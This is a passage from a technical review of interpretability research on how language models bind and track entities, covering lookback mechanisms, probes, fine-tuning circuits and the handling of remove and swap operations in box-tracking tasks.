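A single number is not enough when a text gives several facts about each person. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied texts in which, for example, Jose was born in Austin and now lives in Berlin. They found a grid in two 8-billion-parameter models, with one direction for the person and another for the kind of fact. If Jose is the second person and residence the second kind of fact, "Berlin" belongs in cell (2, 2). The model's score for "Berlin" was highest when its vector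 was in that cell and fell smoothly as the researchers moved the vector away. The texts were artificial, and the experiments don't explain how a model assigns the numbers.

### Pointers, addresses and payloads

Tags are useful only if later computation can retrieve them. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how Llama-3-70B-Instruct does this retrieval in short stories about what characters believe. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. When asked what Carla believes each container holds, the model should answer "coffee" for the cup and "unknown" for the bottle.

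They call the mechanism a lookback. The model makes two copies of some identifying information. One copy, the address, stays at an earlier token beside a payload, the information that may be needed later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. An attention head there copies the payload from the token whose address matches the pointer. In the story about Carla, this happens twice:

1. The model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Carla, the cup and the coffee are all second.
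2. It copies the marks for Carla and the cup to the token "coffee", where they form an address. The payload beside them is the drink's own mark, "second drink".
3. When the question arrives, copies of the marks for Carla and the cup go to the final token as pointers.
4. The pointers match the address at "coffee", so attention brings back the payload, "second drink".
5. "Second drink" now serves as a pointer itself. It leads back to the same token, and this time attention brings back the word "coffee".

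A patching experiment supports this account. Prakash and colleagues wrote a second story in which Carla and the cup come first and the drinks are new, so the answer is the first drink, tea. They copied the vector at the final token from this run into the original run. If the vector already contained the word, the model should output "tea". If it contained only "first drink", the model should output "beer", the first drink in the original story, which is the wrong answer for both stories. Patching anywhere from layer 34 to layer 52 consistently produced "beer". After layer 56, it produced "tea" in all 80 cases.

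The stories can also specify that one character sees the other's actions. Prakash and colleagues patched vectors from a story in which the character can see into one in which she can't, to make the model attribute the extra knowledge to her. Patching the vectors for the sentence about seeing worked in layers 10 to 23, and patching those for the question and answer worked after layer 31. In the layers between, neither patch worked alone, but both together did. A lookback would produce this gap, because changing only the address or only the pointer breaks the match.

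Prakash and colleagues used only stories that the model answered correctly, so they explain how it succeeds but not why it sometimes fails. Lookbacks may also not be the only method. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) builds on their account and reports another way to reach the same stored value without a lookback.

This arrangement suits a model that has no information about future questions, because it can store each fact, with an address, where it occurs in the text and retrieve it only if a question requires it. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues had already traced a similar retrieval process through four groups of attention heads in 2024. But the stories have only two characters and two drinks, while an agent's log may have dozens of objects.

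### Finding one pair among many

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested lists of up to 20 groups, each with two or more items, and found that order alone could not explain how models retrieve an answer. They distinguish three mechanisms. The positional mechanism selects a group by its place in the list, such as second. The lexical mechanism selects the group that contains the word in the question. The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that leads straight to the answer's token.

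In ordinary text all three lead to the same answer, so the researchers designed pairs of texts to tell them apart. The first text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", and the question is what Tim loves. In the second text Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the vector at the final token from the second run into the first, just before the model retrieves the answer.

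| Mechanism | What it looks for | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second pair | jam |
| Lexical | the pair with Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | the token "pie" | pie |

If the patch had no effect, the answer would still be "tea".

A question such as "Who loves tea?" shows why the reflexive mechanism is useful. Information flows only forward, so the vector for "Tim" can't contain anything about "tea," which comes later in the text. A search for "tea" can't find "Tim" directly, so the model first has to obtain a pointer to the name.

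A pointer to "pie" is hard to tell apart from the word "pie" itself. To distinguish them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the original text. The patch no longer made the model give the second text's answer, as expected if it carried a pointer, because the original text had no "cod" to point to. When applied one layer later, after retrieval, the same patch did make the model answer "cod".

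With 20 groups, the positional mechanism dominated at the beginning and end of the list, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the answers after patching. Many of the other answers came from groups near the right position, as if the signal had become blurred. The researchers modeled the score of the answer in group $i$ as

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}.$$

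Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the three mechanisms select. The positional term is a bell curve around $i_P$ whose width $\sigma$ is greatest in the middle of the list. Each of the other two terms raises the score of one group, because the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for that group and 0 for the rest. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the language model's probabilities, this formula scored about 0.95. A version with only an exact position scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every group the same probability.

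The 20% figure comes from tests in which the three signals conflict, so it doesn't mean that models get most questions about the middle of a list wrong. Normally the lexical and reflexive signals make up for a blurred position, but they can weaken too. Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the groups and tested Gemma 2 2B, a small model. The pattern held at first, but the lexical signal weakened as they added more filler. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal nearly disappeared for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. They suggest that this could explain why language models often miss information in the middle of a long text.

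An agent should therefore be most likely to confuse an object that appears once in the middle of a long log, among many similar ones, and may well pick a nearby object instead. A distinctive name should help, since the lexical mechanism depends on the word itself. These predictions come from results on short, regular lists, and larger models may handle long inputs better.

Agents make mistakes of this general kind. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) reports that agents from every model family tested sometimes applied the right tool to the wrong thing. For example, they emailed the wrong Alex, or rescheduled an internal meeting about a product launch when the user meant the launch itself. None of the models chose a wrong tool. Some of the requests were ambiguous, so part of the problem was that the agents acted without asking for clarification. The errors alone don't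 show whether tags got mixed up inside the model.

### Reading whole statements from the model's vectors

If bound words have matching tags, researchers can use the tags to read out complete facts. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) did this with texts about two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favorite food. Ordinary probes first identify the names, countries, occupations and foods at each token. A second step compares the tags and joins each attribute to the name whose tag matches best. The output is a set of statements such as LivesIn(Carol, Italy).

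To find the part of the vectors that holds the tags, Feng and colleagues first erased the difference between the two pairs' tags, which reduced the model's accuracy to chance. They then calculated which small changes, made to a name and an attribute together, would raise the probability of the right answer. Changing 50 of the vectors' 5,120 dimensions was enough to make the model swap the two names' attributes.

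They developed the probes on simple template sentences and tested them on short stories and Spanish translations of the stories. They also created situations in which the model's answers would be wrong. In one, the text began with "Always answer the opposite." In another, they trained the model to give wrong answers whenever the text was in Spanish. The table compares the probes with the model's answers to direct questions. Each score is the number of correct statements in the output divided by the number of distinct statements in the output and the true set combined.

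| Text | Model's answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Stories, told to answer the opposite | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish, trained to answer wrongly | 0.00 | 0.68 |

So a model can represent the facts correctly and still give wrong answers. This supports one explanation for inconsistent subgoals, that a model tracks the state but doesn't use it. But in both cases the researchers had instructed or trained the model to answer wrongly, and it needs the right answer in order to give the opposite one, so unintended mistakes may have other causes.

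A third test, on gender bias, looked at a more ordinary kind of mistake. In one text, a nurse lives in Singapore, a CEO lives in Canada, and the person living in Canada is female. The model tended to follow the stereotype and call the CEO male. The probes were much less biased but still did worse on texts that went against stereotypes, which suggests that bias affects both how the model binds the facts and how it answers. Some of the remaining bias may have come from the probe. Dai and colleagues' grid method reached 95% accuracy on stereotypical texts and 94% on texts that went against stereotypes.

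The propositional probes are far from ready to monitor an agent. They recovered all six facts in only 55% of the stories, while asking the model directly recovered them in 93%. They also detect only a fixed list of names and attributes. When the researchers added a third person, the tag comparison no longer clearly separated the second person from the third.

In all of these texts, each fact stays true throughout. Tang and colleagues point out that earlier work on how language models bind entities in natural language had left out state changes. A plan consists of such changes. Suppose the apple starts in Box 1 and somebody then moves it to Box 2. Information flows only forward, so later text can't change the vector for "apple" in the opening sentence, which still has the tag that links it to Box 1. The model has to override that link at a later token, perhaps by giving a box a new tag, as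 *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) proposes for swaps.

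## What does fine-tuning change in the circuit that tracks entities?

Language models differ a good deal in how well they track entities, partly because of their training data. Developers first pretrain a model on a huge general collection of text, then often fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller or more specialized set. If fine-tuning makes a model better at entity tracking, researchers can compare the circuit that tracks entities before and after to find out what improved.

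### Code helps more than mathematics

In Kim and Schuster's original tests, GPT-3 failed at the box task and GPT-3.5 had some success. They suspected that training on code made the difference, because writing a correct program requires tracking the value of each variable. OpenAI had published too little about the two models' training for anyone to check.

Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, tested the idea by comparing open models with versions of the same models that had additional training on code. They scored boxes that no operation had changed separately from the rest, because a model can get those right by copying the opening description. On the changed boxes, code training clearly helped the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek, but made little difference to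 the smallest Llama 2 or to Gemma. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter Code Llama with additional training to follow instructions, got 64.9% of the changed boxes right.

Extra training on mathematics helped much less than extra training on code. The 34-billion-parameter Code Llama scored 45.5% on changed boxes, and Llemma, the same model further trained on mathematics, scored 47.9%. Kim and colleagues caution that some of the mathematics datasets were far smaller than the code datasets, so the two kinds of training aren't evenly compared.

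*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* tested models on short stories in which somebody tidies a room. A 410-million-parameter model, trained mostly on ordinary text with some code, reached human-level accuracy. The paper measured tracking both by asking models where an object was and by checking whether they gave the right continuation of the story a higher probability than a wrong one. Training to follow instructions raised scores on the direct question by up to 52 percentage points, but it didn't improve scores on the probability test, where one small model fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. A fine-tuned model can therefore answer questions much better without tracking any better, which is one reason to look at the circuit itself.

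### The circuit in Llama-7B

Prakash and colleagues (2024) used a version of the box task without operations. Each of seven boxes is labeled with a random letter and holds one object. The text begins "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box F contains the". The object comes before the box in the description but after it in the question, so the model can't succeed by finding the question's wording earlier in the text and copying what follows. A random guess among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time.

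"Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms: A Case Study on Entity Tracking" compares Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions of it. Vicuna was trained on conversations that users had shared, and Goat and FLoat on the same artificial arithmetic problems. Goat's training used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them, while FLoat's adjusted the original weights directly. Llama-7B correctly answered 66% of questions about what a box contained, Vicuna 67%, and both arithmetic models 82%, although their extra training had nothing to do with boxes.

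To find the circuit in Llama-7B, the researchers used path patching, with replacements from a text that has different objects, labels and question, and worked backward from the answer. They first looked for heads whose replacement directly lowered the probability of the right word, then for heads that influence those heads, and so on. This gave 90 heads in four groups, which they labeled A to D in order of discovery. They then dropped the heads that added less than 1% to the circuit's performance, which left 72 of the model's 1,024. (A few heads count more than once because they work at more than one token.)

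For the question about Box F, information flows through the groups in the opposite order:

1. Group D works at the first "F", in the clause about the apple. Its five heads mostly attend to tokens in that clause and collect information about it.
2. Group C has 20 heads and works at the "F" in the question. It copies what group D collected at the first "F".
3. Group B has seven heads and works at the final "the", where the model predicts the answer. It copies the information from the "F" in the question.
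4. Group A has 40 heads and also works at the final "the". It uses the information from group B to attend to "apple", and copies the content of that token into the prediction.

So groups D, C and B carry information that helps find the word "apple", not the word itself, and group A fetches the word from the "apple" token at the end. Another experiment supports this order. When the researchers blocked the final token from attending to particular earlier tokens, they found that it depends on the question's "F" in the early layers and on the object in the later ones.

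### What the heads pass on

Path patching identifies the heads that matter but not what information they carry, which could be the object itself, the label of the box, or the object's position in the list. Prakash and colleagues designed pairs of texts to distinguish these possibilities. In the original text, the document is in Box X, the pot is in Box Y and the cross is in Box Z, and the question is about Box X. In the second text, the book is in Box A, the cup is in Box B and the computer is in Box C. They copied the heads' outputs from the second text into the run on the original.

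| Question in the second text | What the heads would have to carry | Answer after patching |
|---|---|---|
| Box B | the object | cup |
| Box Y | the box's label | pot |
| Box C | the object's position | cross |

"Cross" is the informative answer in the last row. It doesn't appear in the second text and isn't the right answer to the original question, but it is third in its list, just as "computer" is third in the other list.

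A single head may have no visible effect, and there are too many combinations to try them all. The researchers therefore used component masking, which gives each head a switch and uses training to find the settings that make the expected answer most likely. All 40 heads in group A carried the object, while five of the seven in group B and 14 of the 20 in group C carried position. Prakash and colleagues call group A the value fetchers, group B the position transmitters and group C the position detectors. Group D did not respond clearly to any of the three tests. They call its five heads structure readers because of the tokens they attend to, but their contribution is still unknown. The whole model still answered 58% of questions correctly with all five disabled.

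In further tests, the patched position transmitters led to the expected object in 34% to 38% of cases when the second text had extra words at the start, at the end, or between the object and its box. "Position" here therefore doesn't mean a distance in tokens. The rate fell to 20% when the text mentioned three other boxes first, and to 18% when the relevant clause placed the object "not in" the box. The researchers speculate that the model counts the pairings from the start of the text and also registers how each object relates to its box. The counting would fit the later finding that binding IDs largely record order.

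### The same circuit in the fine-tuned models

Prakash and colleagues tested the 72 heads from Llama-7B in all four models to find out whether fine-tuning had replaced this circuit. They disabled all the other heads by fixing each one's output at its average value. The last column gives the circuit's accuracy as a share of the whole model's.

| Model | Additional training | Whole model | The 72 heads alone | Share recovered |
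|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, without LoRA | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random sets of 72 heads scored 0.01 at most. In both arithmetic models, the circuit's 72 heads alone outperformed the whole of Llama-7B, so these shared heads must work better after the arithmetic training. Patching also showed that each group of heads had the same role in every model.

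The researchers then introduced cross-model activation patching to find the step that had improved. This method runs two models on the same text and moves a vector from one to the other, instead of running one model on two texts. They ran Goat or FLoat on a box question and replaced the outputs of one group of heads in Llama-7B with the outputs of the same heads in the fine-tuned model.

Patching the value fetchers raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model. Patching the position transmitters produced a substantial part of that gain. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning improved both the positional information and the model's ability to use it to fetch the object.

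The full recovery from the value fetchers is weaker evidence than the improvement from the position transmitters. The value fetchers come last in the circuit, so their output in Goat already includes the benefit of every earlier improvement, and copying it into Llama-7B comes close to supplying the answer. When Llama-7B received Goat's positions, it still had to find the object itself, and it did so more often even though its own weights hadn't changed. This also means that the two models encode position in compatible ways, which fine-tuning could easily have disrupted.

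### How much did fine-tuning add?

The 72 heads recover less than 90% of the arithmetic models' accuracy, so those models must use other heads too. When the researchers searched for the circuits in Goat and FLoat from scratch, they found 175 heads in each. The table compares Goat's circuit with the original.

| Group | Llama-7B | Goat-7B | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, value fetchers | 40 | 68 | 27 |
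| B, position transmitters | 7 | 28 | 6 |
| C, position detectors | 20 | 40 | 16 |
| D, structure readers | 5 | 39 | 5 |
| Total | 72 | 175 | 54 |

Prakash and colleagues describe the larger circuit as approximately containing the smaller one. This description is loose, because a quarter of the original heads, most of them value fetchers, are missing from the same group in Goat. The circuits also differ in size partly because of the method. Path patching ranks heads but gives no natural cutoff, and the researchers started with 200 candidates for Goat and FLoat but 90 for Llama-7B.

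At least some of the extra heads could already help with the task before any arithmetic training. When Prakash and colleagues kept only the heads in Goat's circuit active in the original Llama-7B, its accuracy was 77%, compared with 66% for both the 72-head circuit and the whole model. With FLoat's circuit it was 69%. Other heads therefore seem to have been lowering the original model's accuracy. Prakash and colleagues suspect that some heads in the base model push it away from the right answer, as researchers have found in other circuits. Some of the mechanism that appears new after fine-tuning may therefore have existed already, with more interference from other heads.

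### Tasks that the base model can't do

Llama-7B was already fairly good at the static box task before fine-tuning. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that studies of tasks the base model can already do will naturally find that fine-tuning preserves the existing circuit. They chose mathematical tasks at which the base model is weak. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 18.3% to 79.2% on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, and from 15.7% to 91.5% on continuing number sequences.

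They treat the model as a network. Its nodes are attention heads and the other blocks in each layer, and its edges are the connections through which one node's output reaches a later one. To estimate how much an edge matters, they compare a problem with a corrupted version of it, such as one with a minus sign in place of a plus:

$$\text{score} = \left| (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top} \, \frac{1}{5} \sum_{k=1}^{5} \nabla_{e_k} L \right|.$$

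Here $e_{\text{clean}}$ and $e_{\text{corr}}$ are the vectors the edge carries in the two versions. The gradient $\nabla_{e_k} L$ measures how strongly the loss $L$, which depends on the model's output, responds to a small change in the edge's vector. It is averaged over five points between $e_{\text{clean}}$ and $e_{\text{corr}}$. An edge scores high if its vector differs between the two versions and the loss is sensitive to that difference. The researchers kept the top 5% of edges as the circuit and repeated the calculation at checkpoints during fine-tuning.

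Between consecutive checkpoints, the share of edges that entered or left the circuit was two to three times the share of nodes that did. Most of these edges were in the middle layers. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly rewires existing components, whereas the earlier work reported only that it adds a few components.

Some of that gap comes from how the researchers count. A node stays in the circuit as long as any one of its many edges does, so edges will tend to change more. The researchers also judge a circuit by how closely it matches the model, and a circuit that closely matches a base model with 18.3% accuracy mostly reproduces wrong answers. Finding such a circuit therefore doesn't mean that the base model could already do the task.

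A practical test also supports their account. They fine-tuned the model again with LoRA and gave more trainable weights to the five layers whose edges had changed most. Accuracy on addition and subtraction was 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they gave the extra weights to five random layers.

Another difference is that Wang and colleagues trained the model on the tasks they tested, while Prakash and colleagues tested a skill that was absent from the arithmetic data. Training on arithmetic therefore put little pressure on the circuit for that skill to change. Training a model as an agent is probably closer to what Wang and colleagues did, because it directly targets tasks that the base model does badly.

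### Reinforcement learning

Developers now train reasoning models and agents largely with reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt tasks and makes successful behavior more likely. Research on how this changes circuits has focused on mathematics and question answering, so it provides only indirect evidence about entity tracking.

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, tracked the circuits of a small mathematics model during two kinds of training. Training it to imitate worked solutions added many new heads to the circuit, and most of them stayed. A reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at each problem added far fewer, and their number rose and fell with the reward. The same method added many more heads in a small Llama model, which Park and colleagues tentatively attribute to that model's weaker mathematics. That would fit the contrast between the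 box task and the arithmetic tasks, where the weaker starting point also came with more change.

It is less clear that the new heads do the reasoning. If they did, disabling them should lower the model's score. But in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a stronger model's solutions, disabling them raised the score on a 2024 mathematics contest from 40.0% to 53.3%, a difference of only four problems out of 30.

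*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning and found that signals along their internal connections generally became stronger and spread over more connections. It didn't find this consistently with direct preference optimization, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The measurements don't identify what any of these connections compute.

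The closest parallel to cross-model patching is a study of why models abandon a correct answer after a hint such as "I think the answer is B" (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026, *Many Biases, One Circuit*). In three of the five models, eight heads caused most of these switches, and had done so before fine-tuning. The final stage of reinforcement learning strengthened the effect of hints in 12 of 13 tests. The researchers also took two models, from before and after that stage, and exchanged their attention patterns in six middle layers. For hints of this kind, the exchange moved each model 61% to 73% of the way toward the other's behavior. Here, too, training changed how strongly a model used a circuit it already had, but it made the answers worse. *Select and Improve* (2026) similarly found that reinforcement learning on mathematics mostly refined reasoning patterns from pretraining and produced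 no new ones.

Training on environments comes closer to what an agent needs. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to predict how an environment will respond to an action. The model's accuracy on command-line tasks rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. In one task, the trained model correctly predicted that a mail server would reject unknown recipients before it looked up where to send their mail. Changing the routing settings alone therefore wouldn't help, and the model changed its plan before trying anything. Before this training, the model got the order wrong and kept trying things until it ran out of time. The training improved the model's knowledge of the transition function $T$, and this improved a plan. But the evidence comes from the model's predictions and written reasoning, so it doesn't show whether the circuits that track the current state also changed.

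### Better recall of facts that don't change

Nothing ever moves in the texts that Prakash and colleagues used, and the model never chooses an action. Their results explain how fine-tuning helps a model recall where an object is when the text has already stated it. A plan also depends on updates, and here the benefit of arithmetic training nearly disappears. When Kim and colleagues gave Llama-7B and FLoat the box task with operations, the results were:

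| Model | Boxes that no operation touched | Boxes that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 97.9% | 4.3% |
| FLoat-7B | 89.3% | 5.9% |

On the changed boxes, neither model did better than a program that randomly selects up to three objects mentioned in the same clause as the box. The percentages aren't directly comparable with those in the circuit study because the prompts differ. Still, the gain was 16 points on static facts and less than two points when the facts could change.

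A stronger version of this circuit would make an agent more reliable at recalling that the key started in the drawer. If the agent has since taken the key out, the stronger circuit could make it more likely to go back to the drawer for it, unless something else in the model overrides the old fact. Tang and colleagues investigate how models update such facts.

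## What happens inside the model when the situation changes?

When a text puts the jar in Box 2 and later says "Remove the jar from Box 2", the model has to override the link between the jar and the box. It could do this as soon as it processes the removal, or only when it gets a question about Box 2.

### What each method predicts

If a model tracks objects incrementally, a probe at the end of the text should be able to recover every object's location from the model's vectors, whichever box the question is about. If the model gathers facts only when asked, the probe should find the contents of the queried box but not those of the other six.

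Tang and colleagues tested these predictions on the box task with operations. They studied three open models, Gemma 2 2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama 3.1 70B, and did most of their experiments on CodeLlama. They trained three kinds of linear probe on the vector of the final "the" in "Box 1 contains the":

- A global probe says where a particular object is. It has eight options, the seven boxes and "nowhere".
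- A local probe says whether a particular object is in the queried box.
- A mention probe says whether the text mentions the object at all.

In the example with the peach, the watch and the apple in Box 1, the global probe for the clock should output "Box 2" and the local probe should output "no".

The task has 100 possible objects and each text mentions only a few, so a probe that always answers "nowhere" would look very accurate. Tang and colleagues also scored the probes on mentioned objects alone. In CodeLlama, the global probes stayed below 0.3 in every layer, versus about 0.12 for guessing. The local probes reached nearly 0.9, versus 0.5 for guessing. The mention probes did well too, so the final vector records which objects the text has named but not which box each one is in. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same pattern.

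The gap between 0.3 and 0.9 looks larger than it is because choosing among eight options is harder than answering yes or no, and because "no" is the right answer for most mentioned objects, which are in other boxes. The local probes identified 63% of the objects in the queried box, and 57% of the objects they placed there were correct.

A model could also spread its record over many tokens instead of collecting it in the last one. It would then be natural to store the new contents of Box 1 at the "1" in "Put the watch into Box 1", because by then the model has processed everything that determines them. In CodeLlama, probes at these tokens found only 29% of the objects, and only 13% of the objects they reported were right. In the 70B model, the figures were 51% and 15%. Even at the box number in the question, the figures for CodeLlama were 36% and 9%. The contents are much easier to read two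 tokens later, at "the".

### No step-by-step updating across layers

Once the question arrives, a model could still work through the operations in order across successive layers. Box 1 first held the peach, then the peach and the watch, and finally the peach, the watch and the apple. If the model computed these states in sequence, a probe for the first state should work best in an early layer, and probes for the later states should work best in later layers.

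Tang and colleagues trained probes for each earlier state of the queried box and tested them on texts that the model had answered correctly. The earlier states were readable in roughly the same layers as the final state, but less accurately, as one would expect if the probes were picking up the objects that the earlier and final states share. The model therefore seems to combine the operations in parallel. Small models trained on permutations can work differently. Tang and colleagues suspect that this is because operations in the box task name the objects outright, so a model can collect the names.

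This evidence is limited because CodeLlama is bad at the task, and a model that tracked well might store more. With the plain prompt used for the probes, and excluding empty boxes, CodeLlama gave the exact contents of changed boxes at most 29% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B scored between 26% and 56% with that prompt, although adding two worked examples raised its score to 91% for boxes that had changed once. A failed linear probe also does not prove that the information is missing, as the "black" and "white" probes on Othello-GPT showed. The case against incremental tracking is stronger if the way models carry out each operation also fits the alternative.

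### Put, remove and move

"Put" creates a new object-box pair, much as the opening description does. Using path patching, Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama handles it with a circuit of four groups of attention heads, like the circuit Prakash and colleagues found for facts that never change. The two circuits share some of the heads that transmit an object's position and fetch its name. Most of the heads that first tie the object to its box differ, but they do the same job, since the researchers could swap them between the circuits and still get the right objects.

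CodeLlama's first word was correct in 91% of the texts with one "put", but it gave the complete list in only 19%. It usually named only the original objects or only the added ones. This mistake is easier to explain if the model retrieves each pair separately than if it reads from an updated list of contents.

"Remove" is harder to study because the correct result is that a word does not appear. Tang and colleagues compared texts with and without a removal and recorded the model's raw score for each object as the next word. Adding the removal raised the scores of most objects but raised the removed object's score least, so that object fell in the ranking. It also fell, though less, when it was removed from a different box than the one in the question. This suggested that the model was suppressing the object for every box, and the same pattern appeared in several models without code training.

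To find the source of the suppression, they trained probes to classify each object-box pair as present, removed or never there. In the sentence "Remove the jar from Box 2", the probes could detect "removed" at both "jar" and "2". They then erased this information from one token at a time. Erasing it at "jar" in the early layers made the model name the jar again, but erasing it at "2" did not, even though the probe was more accurate there. The model's output thus depends on a "remove tag" attached to the object, not on the more specific information attached to the box.

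Word order helps explain this. In "Remove the jar from Box 2", the model computes the vector for "jar" before it processes "Box 2", so a tag on "jar" can't depend on which box the sentence names. "From Box 2, remove the jar" might produce a more specific tag, but Tang and colleagues always put the object first.

The tags also don't build up into a running list. Probes trained at later operations to recover all the earlier changes did little better than chance. The removal mechanism is only partly understood. Attempts to trace how the tag reaches the answer through positional information had at most about 15% success. In ordinary removal texts, the suppression was about as strong when CodeLlama answered wrongly as when it answered correctly, so the tag doesn't explain most of its mistakes there.

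"Move" combines the other two operations. The model puts a remove tag on the object and links the object to the new box at that box's number. Erasing the tag at the object's word made the object reappear in its old box, as it did for a removal.

### Three failures that the tag predicts

The original box task can't reveal this flaw. It never has two objects with the same name, and it removes only objects that are in the box, so suppressing the jar everywhere always gives the right answer. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three situations in which this suppression should give the wrong answer.

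A removal instruction can name the wrong box. For example, the pill is in Box 0 and the hat is in Box 3, the instruction is "Remove the hat from Box 0," and the question is what Box 3 contains. The hat isn't in Box 0, so the instruction changes nothing and the answer should include the hat, but the tag suppresses it.

The tag can cause an error when two objects have the same name. For example, Box 0 contains a pill, and Box 3 contains a jar and another pill. After the pill is removed from Box 0, Box 3 should still contain both of its objects, but the tag suppresses "pill" there too.

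The apple starts in Box 0 and the peach in Box 1. The peach is then removed from Box 1 and put in Box 0. Box 0 should now contain both, but in the model, the tag from the earlier removal can outweigh the later "put".

The table shows how often each model left out the object as predicted. The repair columns give the share of these failures that the researchers fixed by erasing the tag in the best single layer.

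| Situation | Failures, 13B | Failures, 70B | Repaired, 13B | Repaired, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Two objects of the same name | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| An object put back | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The two-pill case is the most convincing because nothing in its texts suggests that the writer made a mistake, and the 70B model still failed on more than a quarter of them. When a text removes the hat from a box that never held it, a reader might suppose that the writer named the wrong box, so leaving out the hat is a defensible answer.

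When an object is put back, the prediction holds only for the 13B model. The 70B model failed on about three of the 300 texts, so it must have some way to let a later "put" override a tag. With so few failures, its repair rate on these texts is almost meaningless. The 13B model's low repair rate makes sense because the right answer depends on which operation came last, and erasing a tag doesn't provide that information.

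### After a swap, the model redirects the lookup

In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg tested the same question by swapping items instead of removing them. In their texts, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The items in Box S and Box R are then swapped, and the question is what Box R now contains.

A model could respond to the swap by storing two new pairs, Box R with the sock and Box S with the rabbit. Or it could keep the original pairs and change only where it looks. Suppose the pairs have the binding IDs 0, 1 and 2 in order of appearance. A swap of pairs $i$ and $j$ then acts as a rule for redirecting lookups:

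$$\rho(i) = j, \qquad \rho(j) = i.$$

Here $\rho$ gives the ID that the model looks up instead of the original one. Every other ID stays the same.

In the example, Box R has ID 0. The swap makes $\rho(0) = 1$, so the model retrieves the object with ID 1, which is the sock. The model's vectors still pair the sock with Box S.

Oh and Demberg patched vectors between texts that differed in one detail, to trace how that detail reaches the answer. The information about which boxes to swap passed through the swap sentence, but the object's name traveled directly from the opening description to the final token. If the model had stored new box-object pairs, the name should have passed through a new representation of Box R after the swap.

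They also patched the period that ends the swap sentence. This had a weaker effect than patching the final token, where the model answers, and only for questions about the box in the original question. Patching the final token had an effect for questions about any of the three boxes. The model therefore has some information about the swap before the question, but not a complete new state. The results were similar with five boxes and an additional, irrelevant swap.

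Path patching then identified the attention heads involved. In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of 672 heads were enough to choose the right object 89% of the time, with all the others fixed at their average outputs. The researchers repeated the search in three more models:

| Model | Whole model | Circuit alone | Random heads | Heads in circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 38 of 672 |
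| Gemma 3 12B | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 83 of 768 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 42 of 672 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 40 of 1,024 |

Random heads do about as well as a guess among three objects.

One group of heads in the circuit selects the position to read from. Oh and Demberg tested this by writing a second text in which the answer was the first object listed, then copying only these heads' attention weights into the run on the original text. The score for "rabbit", the first object in the original, rose by 6.79. In a control text with the same order but a new object, the new object's score rose by only 0.26. The heads therefore carry an address, as in the lookbacks Prakash and colleagues described, not the object itself.

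Gemma and Llama models perform this step differently. An attention head compares a vector at the later token, the query, with a vector at each earlier token, the key. In Gemma 2 9B, changing the binding ID in either the query or the keys redirected the head to another pair, and changing both canceled the effect, as expected if the head matches the query's binding ID to a key's. This pattern was weaker in Gemma 3 12B. In the Llama models, changing the keys had a large effect, changing the query had little, and the two changes did not cancel out. The Llama models seem to keep most of the binding information in the keys, so a method for monitoring or repairing lookups in Gemma may not work in Llama. All of these texts use objects with one-token names, and nearly all involve a single swap, so they don't show what happens when one redirection has to build on another.

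### Does an operation leave anything behind?

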